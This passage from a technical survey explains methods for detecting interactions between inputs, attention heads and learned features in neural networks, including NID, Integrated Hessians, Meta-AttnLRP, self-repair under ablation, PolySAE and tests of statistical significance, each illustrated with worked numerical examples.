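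For each first-layer unit, NID sorts the inputs by absolute weight and takes the top two, the top three and so on as candidate sets. In the example, the only candidates are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₂, x₃}. NID then adds up each candidate's strength over all the first-layer units. With 30 inputs and 140 units, it scores at most 4,060 of about a billion possible sets. A simpler version scores every pair of inputs instead.

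Tsang and colleagues decide where to cut off the ranking by fitting an additive model and adding the top candidates one at a time until its accuracy on held-out data stops improving. This selects useful interactions but does not control the false discovery rate, a problem a later section covers.

On the ten synthetic functions, NID's pairwise ranking had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Sorokina and colleagues' tree-based method, Additive Groves, and 0.76 for the H-statistic. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one.

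Tsang and colleagues got these results from networks they trained for the purpose, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. In one version, they also added a small separate network for each input, so that the main network would not have to represent main effects. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another. The second function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which the separate networks could approximate as a sum of three curves. NID may therefore work less well on a network trained without these measures.

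Weights alone can also give false interactions. In the example, z counts both paths as positive. But when both second-layer units are active, the paths contribute 1 and −1 and cancel, so the hidden unit has no effect on the output. NID also leaves out the bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. If all the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the bias is 10, the sum is always positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the unit is linear. The strength of {x₁, x₂} is still 4.

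Tsang and colleagues also report difficulty with overlapping pairwise interactions, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. A unit with large weights from all three inputs suggests a third-order interaction, although this function has none.

Liu and colleagues instead measure strength by removing all the connections and restoring them from strongest to weakest. An interaction begins when its inputs, and no others, have a path to the output, and it ends when another input joins them. Its strength is the difference between the weight thresholds at which it begins and ends. If the example unit had a strong direct connection to the output, {x₁, x₂} would begin at 2 and end at 0.5, for a strength of 1.5 before rescaling. They prove that small changes in the weights do not change the measure much. Like NID, however, the method is for feedforward networks.

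Some forecasting models are feedforward networks with a fixed input window. If the inputs are 168 hourly readings, each reading has its own weights, and NID can score all 14,028 pairs of readings without running the network.

### Why attention needs a different method

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine information from different positions through attention. For a given position, an attention head computes a score s_j for each token j that it can draw on, and outputs

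Σ a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k).

The vector v_j carries information from token j, and the softmax formula for a_j makes the attention weights add up to 1. Each a_j multiplies v_j much as w_ri multiplies an input in a feedforward network, except that a_j depends on the text, while w_ri is fixed after training.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores are both 0, so each has an attention weight of 0.5. Replacing the first token with one that has a score of 1.1 changes the attention weights to 0.75 and 0.25. This halves the second token's contribution, although neither that token nor any trained parameter has changed. The two tokens interact through the softmax, even without a ReLU.

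NID's formula also fails because a transformer applies the same weight matrices at every position, so no weight is specific to, say, the fifth word. Its feedforward layers also process each position separately. A large weight in the first of these layers therefore shows how the coordinates of one position's vector combine, not which tokens interact.

### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

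Gradients avoid this problem because they depend on the input as well as the weights. For a smooth function, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j measures how the slope in x_i changes with x_j. If the two inputs do not interact, it is zero everywhere. The matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

A derivative at one point may miss interactions elsewhere, so some methods average over a path. Integrated gradients does this for single inputs, following a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

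IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Janizek and colleagues introduced Integrated Hessians in 2021 by applying the same procedure to IG_i itself. For two different inputs, the result is

IH_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

For the function x₁x₂ with a baseline of 0, the mixed derivative is 1 and the integral of αβ is 1/4. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, IH₁₂ and IH₂₁ are each 1.5, so their sum is half of the mixed difference of 6. The other half is assigned to the scores for x₁ and x₂ alone, IH₁₁ and IH₂₂, although neither input has any effect while the other is at its baseline.

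*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) describes this as leakage. It occurs because the path changes both inputs at once, so it never measures one input's effect with the other held at its baseline. A large single-input score from Integrated Hessians is therefore not necessarily a main effect.

For text, each token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the full Hessian is far too large to store. An analyst can instead compute the Hessian's product with one token's change from the baseline, which gives that token's interactions with all the others. For 100 tokens and 50 points along the path, this takes 5,000 products, each requiring more computation than an ordinary run of the model.

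### When the mixed derivative is zero everywhere it exists

ReLU networks are a special difficulty for second derivatives. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The output f(1, 1) is 1, while f(0, 0), f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are all 0, so the mixed difference for changing both inputs from 0 to 1 is 1. But f is 0 where x₁ + x₂ is less than 1, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 where the sum is greater than 1. Both expressions are additive, so the mixed derivative is zero on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and does not exist on the line itself.

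The whole interaction comes from the bend at that line, and sampled points almost never fall on it. Standard software returns a second derivative of zero even on the line, so the computed value of IH₁₂ is 0. The Integrated Hessians scores should add up to 1, the change in the output, but their sum is about 0.31.

One solution is to smooth the bend by replacing ReLU(z) with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(kz))/k, which becomes sharper as k increases. With k = 10, the mixed derivative is 2.5 on the line and falls towards zero on either side, but the mixed difference is 0.86 instead of 1 because smoothing slightly changes the network. With k = 100, the mixed difference is 0.99, but nearly all of the mixed derivative lies so close to the line that a coarse sample of the path can miss it. With k = 1, the mixed difference is only 0.24.

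Many language models use smooth activation functions, and the softmax is also smooth, so their mixed derivatives are not identically zero. These derivatives may still change sharply over short distances.

The alternative is to use finite steps that cross the line. For example, if both inputs move from 0.4 to 0.6, the mixed difference is 0.2, which reveals the interaction. The four-corner statistic described earlier avoids very small steps by swapping values between real data points.

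An analyst can also take a finite difference of gradients. At x₁ = 0.5, the slope in x₁ is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 0, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. One backward pass gives the slopes for every input, so changing one input and repeating the pass tests it against all the others. For n inputs, n + 1 backward passes give an estimate for every pair, but only in one context.

### Contextual decomposition

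Contextual decomposition (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) was an early method designed specifically for sequence models. It applies to LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and store information in a memory, c_t. At each step the memory is

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t.

The forget gate f_t multiplies the old memory to control how much remains, and the input gate i_t multiplies the new content g_t to control how much enters. The network computes f_t, i_t and g_t from the current token and its own previous output, so these multiplications let earlier words change the effect of later ones.

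The method divides every internal quantity into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves the rest of the text:

1. It divides weighted sums directly, since each term belongs to one part or the other.
2. For a nonlinear function such as tanh, it measures how much each part changes the result when added first and when added last, then averages the two, as a Shapley value does.
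3. For a product, it credits the phrase only with the product of the two phrase parts. The other products go to the rest of the text, with separate rules for bias terms.

For example, suppose the input gate is 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from the phrase, and the new content is 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from the phrase. Their product is 0.48. The phrase receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the rest of the text receives 0.28.

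The phrase part of the network's last output gives the phrase's contribution to the logit. To measure a negation, Murdoch, Liu and Yu subtract the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole expression. If "not" scored −0.5, "bad" −2 and "not bad" 1, the interaction would be 3.5. This resembles a mixed difference, but the network always processes the complete text, so unfamiliar mask tokens cannot distort the result.

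The disadvantage is that the division depends on the rules. Crediting the phrase with half of each mixed product would be equally consistent with the network's output but would give different interactions. Each phrase also needs its own decomposition, so the number of calculations grows quickly. Scoring every pair of words in a 100-word text would take 5,050 decompositions, one for each pair and one for each single word.

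The rules were also specific to LSTM gates. For transformers, researchers have developed attention rules that work backwards from the output. AttnLRP, from 2024, starts with a logit and distributes it back through the layers until each input token has a score. This takes a single backward pass, but the scores do not show which tokens interact.

Attention also makes single-token scores unreliable when information is redundant. Suppose two tokens each have an attention score of 5 and carry the value 1, while a third has a score of 0 and carries the value 0. The head's output is 0.997 with all three, 0.993 if either of the first two is hidden, and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding one token barely changes the output because most of its attention shifts to the other. The gradient with respect to either token's attention score is also only about 0.002.

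*GIM* (2025) identifies this self-repair in the softmax as a general problem for tests of attribution methods, and introduces a gradient method that changes the backward pass to account for it. The method was more faithful than other gradient-based methods in tests on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. It improves the individual scores but does not list interacting pairs.

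### Meta-AttnLRP

Baniecki and colleagues' paper, first posted in May 2026, obtains pairwise interactions from any method that scores single tokens. It measures how much the score of token i changes when token j becomes visible. Let φ_i(S) be the score of token i when only the tokens in S are visible. The meta-attribution from j to i is the average of

φ_i(S with i and j) − φ_i(S with i)

over random orders in which the other tokens become visible, where S contains the tokens that come before j. Token i itself is always visible. Its individual effect is its score when every other token is masked. This effect and the meta-attributions from all the other tokens add up to the original score of token i.

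When the scores are Shapley values, the result in each direction is half the Shapley-Taylor index. In the earlier "never fails" example, "never" has a Shapley value of 0.75, which is the sum of its effect alone (−2) and a meta-attribution of 2.75 from "fails".

Baniecki and colleagues compare several versions on f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of 0. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 20, of which 18 comes from the interaction. Their formulas give the following values.

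| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ on the score of x₁ | x₁ on the score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 |

All three meta-attributions correctly separate the individual effects, 2 and 0, from the interaction. But they disagree about the interaction's size and direction, and the last row adds up to 56 instead of 20. The function has only one interaction between x₁ and x₂, and the mixed difference is the same whichever input changes first. The direction therefore comes from the scoring method and is not evidence that one input controls the other.

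Meta-AttnLRP uses AttnLRP for the scores. Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate it on a transformer with 760 parameters that adds and subtracts two integers. When the second number is −5, the minus sign between the numbers adds 5.38 to the score of −5, while −5 changes the score of the minus sign by −1.95. AttnLRP alone would give an analyst only two totals with opposite signs.

They then tested it on eight Gemma 3 language models, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In each of 21 prompts, they labelled two to four pairs of tokens that they expected to interact, such as "not" and "bad" or "sodium" and "metal". They measured recall, the share of labelled pairs that ranked among the strongest K percent of all pairs, for K up to 15.

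The first-order baseline scores a pair of tokens by adding their AttnLRP scores and taking the absolute value of the sum. Scores of 2 and −1.9 therefore give a pair score of only 0.1, although both tokens matter. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because first-order methods fail when scores cancel. The rule also makes the baseline easier to beat than one that adds absolute values, which would give this pair 3.9.

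They plot recall curves for the Gemma models and find no significant differences between model sizes. They describe the analysis as illustrative and say that a rigorous comparison would also need to measure faithfulness. The labels are another limitation, because they record which words people expected to interact, and a model may rely on different pairs. Some of the strong interactions in their examples are also between pieces of a single word, such as "class" and "ify", and would disappear if the units were whole words.

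The numerical comparisons with first-order methods come from models that match images with text. For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues measured how well each method linked the words in a caption to the correct objects in an image. The table gives the scores before and after they applied the meta-attribution procedure.

| Underlying method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.25 → 0.90 |
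| MaskCLIP | 0.30 → 0.86 | 0.25 → 0.89 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.25 → 0.84 |

FIxLIP, an interaction method that uses only masking, scored 0.76 with one object and 0.79 with four. The gains are largest with four objects because a single map for the whole caption cannot link each word to its own object. These results are good evidence for the general procedure, but they do not test Meta-AttnLRP on language.

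Meta-AttnLRP also requires masking, and needs about as many maskings as ProxySPEX. Baniecki and colleagues used a budget of 32(n − 1) maskings for n tokens, or 3,168 for 100 tokens, and each masking requires both a forward and a backward pass. The results also depend on AttnLRP's rules. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed in 2017 that earlier rules of this type can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

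### Cost, access and errors compared with masking

Masking works on any model that returns a usable output, such as a log-probability. The other methods need the weights or internal values, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

| Method | Cost for 100 inputs | Access | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs | Outputs only | Odd responses to masks; missed interactions |
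| NID | No runs after training | Weights of a feedforward network | False interactions from cancelling paths or units that never bend |
| Integrated Hessians | 100 Hessian products per point on the path | Weights and gradients | Zero for ReLU networks; leakage into single-input scores |
| Contextual decomposition | One decomposition per word or phrase | Internal values of an LSTM | Depends on the rules for dividing products |
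| Meta-AttnLRP | About 3,200 masked runs with backward passes | Weights and gradients | Errors from both masking and AttnLRP |

An analyst could also combine gradients with masking, using a fast gradient estimate to choose 50 pairs from a 100-word text and then computing their mixed differences with the rest of the text visible. This would take at most 151 runs, compared with 5,051 for all the pairs. The masked runs would identify false interactions among the chosen pairs, but they could not find interacting pairs that the gradient estimate had left out.

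## Detecting interactions between attention heads and learned features

An analyst can also measure interactions between parts of the network itself. The analyst ablates, or switches off, internal components rather than masking words, and records how the output changes.

In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

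### What adds up in the residual stream

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the final residual stream at a position as

r = Σ C_i,

where C_i is the vector that component i added there. This sum is exact. If we hold the normalisation factor fixed, the logit of a chosen token is also a sum, with one term for each component and a constant. A component's term is its direct effect.

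However, the sum describes a single run. It does not predict the output when a component is missing, because later components read what earlier ones wrote. Suppose head A writes 2 in the direction of the correct answer, and a later component B writes −0.5 times the value it reads there. The output is 1 with both, 2 with A alone, and 0 with B alone or with neither. The mixed difference is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1.

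Components in sequence can interact even when everything is linear, as in this example, where B's output is a multiple of A's and vanishes if either component is switched off. Inputs to a feedforward network, by contrast, interact only through a nonlinear function. Real transformers also have nonlinear attention and MLPs.

Normalisation creates interactions even between components that never read each other's output. Suppose the stream is (0, 4), two heads in the last layer each add (3, 0), and the model divides the result by its length before reading the first coordinate. Before the division, that coordinate is 0 with neither head, 3 with either head alone and 6 with both, so the heads' effects are additive. After the division, the values are 0, 0.6 and 0.83, and the mixed difference is 0.83 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.37.

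### Redundancy and synergy

For two components, the mixed difference is the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, minus the drop from removing both. It can be positive or negative, as two hypothetical pairs of heads illustrate.

| | Redundant pair | Synergistic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with both heads | 4 | 4 |
| First head off | 3.5 | 1 |
| Second head off | 3.5 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |
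| Sum of single losses | 1 | 6 |
| Joint loss | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed difference | −3 | 2 |

When two heads are redundant, either can replace the other, so the loss from removing both exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The loss from removing both is less than that sum when the heads are synergistic, because they depend on each other and removing either one already causes most of the loss.

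The best-studied real case of redundancy is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads act as backups, and removing them together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

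The names for types of interaction are not standard. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports ablations of heads and neurons in medical language models. In a single, unreplicated measurement on AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the single effects, a shortfall of 24 percent. The paper calls this redundancy because the two effects overlap, but by the definitions above it is synergy. Both descriptions fit a head that feeds a neuron, since removing either one interrupts the same pathway. Analysts should therefore report the four outputs, or at least the sign convention, along with the label.

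A pair can also be redundant in one context and synergistic in another, which an average would hide. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, therefore record both the largest positive and the largest negative mixed difference for each pair over all contexts. They calculate these from the loss, with the sign reversed so that positive still means synergy. On the IOI task, they tested all 1,024 combinations of their ten units and found both redundant backup heads and synergistic pairs. A disadvantage of taking a maximum is that random errors make the largest of many estimates too high on average.

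### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablated component by changing their output, so the ablation does less damage than the component's direct effect would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained such robustness.

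Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. On average, it made up for only part of the lost effect, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded that effect, so that removing the head improved the model's prediction.

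They attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything else in the stream. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the remaining contributions grow by 2 percent, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

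The ablation method matters here as much as the choice of mask does for text. An analyst can replace a head's output with zeros, its average, or its output on another text. Zeroing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to it. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

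Larger models can compensate for more than one missing head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed up to 63.7 percent of the benefit that a model gets from repetition. The loss was only 4.7 percent in GPT-2 medium and was smallest in GPT-2 large, at 3.6 percent. An analyst who ablated only those five heads in either model might conclude that they hardly matter.

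#### Finding the backups

A perfectly dormant backup has no effect until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model may not distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate with the main components present and again with them removed, then ranks the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows.

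The change in a candidate's effect is, apart from its sign, a mixed difference that treats all the removed components as one unit. It therefore includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set, without separating them. Measuring this change takes two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 in total for the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 small.

On the IOI task, the ranking had an AUC of 0.941 for the eight known backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. The selected heads also carried out the repair, because holding their outputs at their original values after removing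 the name movers sharply reduced the margin.

The method requires the analyst to supply the main components, and its clearest results come from GPT-2 small, whose backup heads were already known. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected improved the explanation more than adding random heads, which is a much easier comparison.

#### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components were already working against the ablated component, and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. The term "backup" suggests instead that they become active when another component fails. In the first example, component B opposes head A before the ablation. A has a direct effect of 2, but removing it causes a drop of only 1 because B's opposition disappears with it. Self-repair is therefore 1, even though B follows the same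 rule throughout.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a steady opposition from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons' true-or-false signal to a multiple λ of its normal value, where 1 is normal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and measured the contribution of later components:

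E(λ) = own + γλ.

A negative slope γ means that the component opposes the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 with an R squared of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its response would instead be flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The slope is also the mixed difference between the component and the signal when λ goes from 0 to 1, so these interactions exist in the undisturbed network.

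Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may be different for other components. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, but the two studies used different models, tasks and components.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small supports the idea of steady opposition. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads with a negative effect on the correct name account for 39 percent of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. One of these heads suppresses tokens the model is already predicting, so it has less to suppress without the name movers.

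### Interactions among 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B

These studies start from a component that the analyst already considers important. To search more widely, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. ProxySPEX is their method of fitting boosted trees to randomly masked inputs. They used 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a collection of exam-style tests.

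They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, so each analysis covered 96 heads. For each group they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on the first 120 questions. This took about 2.5 hours per group on one GPU. They then used the fitted proxy to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

Main effects accounted for most of the variance in the proxy in the first three layers, while interactions accounted for a much larger share in the deeper layers than in the early ones. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the early layers as "predominantly linear" and reports that later interactions mostly involve heads in the same layer. Same-layer pairs make up only 1,488 of the 4,560 possible pairs, so their number does not explain why they account for most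 of the later interactions.

Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, so they must interact through later computation, such as normalisation or a later MLP. The experiment may also have created part of the interaction. When Butler and colleagues switched off some heads in a layer, they scaled up the others to compensate, so keeping 16 of the 32 heads doubled the output of each remaining head. The effect of removing one head therefore depended on how many others remained, which is an interaction within a layer. They used the same scaling rule at every depth, so it does not readily explain why the interactions grew stronger in later layers.

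Using accuracy as the output can also create interactions, because a question counts as correct only if the right answer scores higher than the others. Repeating the analysis with the logit difference between answers would test for this.

At all three pruning levels in all three layer groups, reduced models chosen with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those chosen by a LASSO with main effects only or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. Some reduced models even outperformed the complete one. The comparison supports the claim that the interactions are useful for choosing heads, because the test questions were not used to choose them. But each test question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the study covers only one model and one subject.

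### Interactions between crosscoder features

A head or neuron often has several unrelated functions, so researchers also look for learned features, directions in a network's internal vectors that each correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of such directions and reconstructs each internal vector from a few of them:

reconstruction = b + Σ z_i d_i.

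Here z_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant. A crosscoder reconstructs several layers at once in the same way, using one shared set of features. Both reconstructions are additive in the features, but the layer that processes the result generally isn't.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) turns this mismatch into a measure of interaction. It starts from the idea that if the features fully explained a network, they would provide a short proof of how well the network performs. Such a proof has to limit the error at each layer, and the limit has three parts:

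1. the error from the previous layer, multiplied by the most that this layer can amplify a difference
2. the distance between the layer's output for all the features together and a sum of functions of one feature each
3. the distance between that sum and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer.

The second part measures how far the layer is from the chosen additive function, so the paper uses it to define interaction. For an MLP, it chooses a simple additive function that counts only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one with the largest input in absolute value. If feature i dominates neuron k, then leaving out feature j adds an error of at most

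I(i, j) = (length of neuron k's output weights) × |input from j to neuron k|,

apart from a scaling constant.

I(i, j) is an upper limit, not a mixed difference. Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and an output weight vector of norm 2, and receives 3 from feature i and 1 from feature j. Then I(i, j) is 2, but the mixed difference is 0 because the neuron just adds the two inputs. If the input from j is −1 instead, I(i, j) is still 2, but the features now interact, since the neuron outputs 2 with both, 3 with i alone and 0 with j alone. Like Neural Interaction Detection, the measure identifies features that feed into the same neuron, whether or not they interact there.

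The experiments used a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers averaged the measure over 10,000 tokens and used it to group the features in one layer into 73 clusters. To test whether the features in a cluster shared a meaning, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five of them and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

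That result is well above chance, but it concerns meaning rather than interaction. Features with related meanings are often active in the same texts, so clusters based on co-occurrence might do as well. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions it judged. Ablations based on the new measure gave similar results to ablations based on Shapley-Taylor indices, which is better evidence that the measure captures interaction.

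The amount of interaction also depends on the crosscoder. In the standard version, the dominant feature supplied on average 30 percent of the total absolute input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, although the language model had not changed. Interactions between learned features therefore depend on both the network and the chosen dictionary.

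The explicit measure covers only MLP layers, not attention or normalisation. The paper also reports that its error bounds are too loose to prove anything useful about a complete model.

### PolySAE

Another approach is to include interactions in the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of features to the SAE's reconstruction:

reconstruction = b + Σ z_i a_i + λ₂ Σ z_i z_j b_ij + λ₃ Σ z_i z_j z_k c_ijk.

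PolySAE's quadratic term gives each pair of features a direction that contributes only when both are active, and its cubic term does the same for triples. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature combine to represent "Starbucks", while a standard SAE could only add the two directions or use a separate feature for the company. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn independently. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, 64 for GPT-2 small, which increases the parameter count by about 3 percent.

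These interactions differ from those in the crosscoder study because they describe how features combine to form a vector inside the network, not how the next layer responds to those features or how the output changes.

Koromilas and colleagues checked whether the quadratic term merely reflects which features occur together. In GPT-2 small, the strength of a pair's interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active. The corresponding correlation for the covariance of standard SAE features was 0.82, which is unsurprising because covariance measures how features vary together. The low correlation makes simple co-occurrence an unlikely explanation for the interactions, but it does not show that they are meaningful, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

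As a test of whether the interactions were meaningful, GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 1 how well each one matched the concept that its two features would form together. Of 70,000 pairs, 8,550 (12 percent) scored above 0.9. How impressive this is depends on how often randomly paired features would score above 0.9.

They also tried to steer GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts, using 12 prompts for each. With the "Canada" and "oil" features, for example, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE improved the rank of the target word in 230 of 324 cases and did better than a standard SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. However, they steered by adding the two features' individual directions, not the pair's direction b_ij, so the results show that PolySAE learns useful single features but don't test the interaction term.

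The reconstruction errors raise further doubt. PolySAE can represent everything a standard SAE can, so if products of features were an important part of the network's vectors, including them should reduce the error. Across twelve combinations of model and SAE type, the reported error fell in three, stayed the same in two and rose in seven, mostly by small amounts. Classification from a single feature did improve, by about 8 points of F1 on average, but this again concerns the features rather than their interactions. The largest model had about 2 billion parameters.

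A more direct test would remove b_ij for one pair, keep both features' individual directions, and measure the change in the language model's output. Repeating the test with the pair directions of randomly chosen features that are active equally often would show whether the learned interaction matters more than an arbitrary change of the same size.

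## Testing whether a measured interaction exceeds chance

A mixed difference measured on a frozen network with deterministic outputs has no random error, so a p-value is useful only if the analyst wants to generalise beyond that measurement. In that case, the analyst must specify what could have varied.

When an analyst fits a curve to a network's outputs, statistical software treats the misfit as noise without checking whether it is. The misfit is really the part of the function that the curve cannot follow. SAILS, a method by Heiß and colleagues, uses an F-test to decide whether the local effect of one input depends on another. The test assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but the local effects come straight from the model and contain no such errors. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore treat their p-values as a heuristic.

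### Four sources of randomness

Random variation can come from the choice of inputs, the choice of masks, repeated training or sampled text.

In the first section's example, the average mixed difference over 200 sentences was 0.4 logits. If the sentences are a random sample and their mixed differences have a standard deviation of 2.6, the standard error is 2.6/√200 = 0.18, which gives the p-value of 0.03. This result describes the frozen network's average behavior over sentences of this kind, and a second network trained in the same way might behave differently.

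A few extreme sentences can dominate such an average. *AICO* (2025) avoids this for single inputs by masking an input of a trained network and counting the samples on which the input has a positive effect. In a simulated task, the test identified exactly the inputs that mattered. Counting also works for mixed differences. If positive and negative values were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would have a probability of about 0.006.

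When the analyst estimates an average over contexts, such as a Fourier coefficient, from a random sample of maskings, the estimate has sampling error. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.1 with 400 maskings and 0.01 with 40,000. The true coefficient is fixed for a given frozen network and text, so running every possible masking would remove the error. A small p-value means only that the analyst has run enough maskings to distinguish the coefficient from zero for that text.

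A conclusion about the training method requires several networks. Suppose ten training runs give mixed differences with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.16, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.03. If the runs differ only in their random seeds, the conclusion applies only to the training set they share. If the analyst tests 200 sentences on each network, the 2,000 mixed differences still provide only ten independent observations of the training method, so the analyst should average them within each network before running the t-test.

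Text sampled from a frozen network varies even when the prompt is fixed. Suppose a language model answers correctly in 50 of 100 samples without hints, 60 of 100 with either of two hints alone, and 80 of 100 with both. The mixed difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is 9.4 points, so the effects of the hints may well be additive on this scale. More samples would reduce the error, but the estimate would still apply only to this network and prompt. Where possible, the analyst can avoid sampling error by computing the probability of the correct answer directly.

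A conclusion about the process that generated the data also requires measured outcomes, because retrained networks may all make the same mistake, no matter how many there are. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution to a model's output but do not test whether the input is relevant to the outcome once the other inputs are known. The paper's own method tests this relevance without retraining, but only for single inputs.

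Another option, proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is to test explanations of the trained network against networks with randomised weights or shuffled training labels. If b of B such networks give a result at least as strong as the trained network's, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if two of 99 do, the p-value is 0.03.

Networks with random weights usually contain interactions too, so this comparison does not test a null hypothesis of additivity. A network trained on shuffled labels may have only weak effects of any kind. The real network could then differ from it because it has learned strong main effects, even if it has learned no interaction.

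### Tukey's test for one observation per cell

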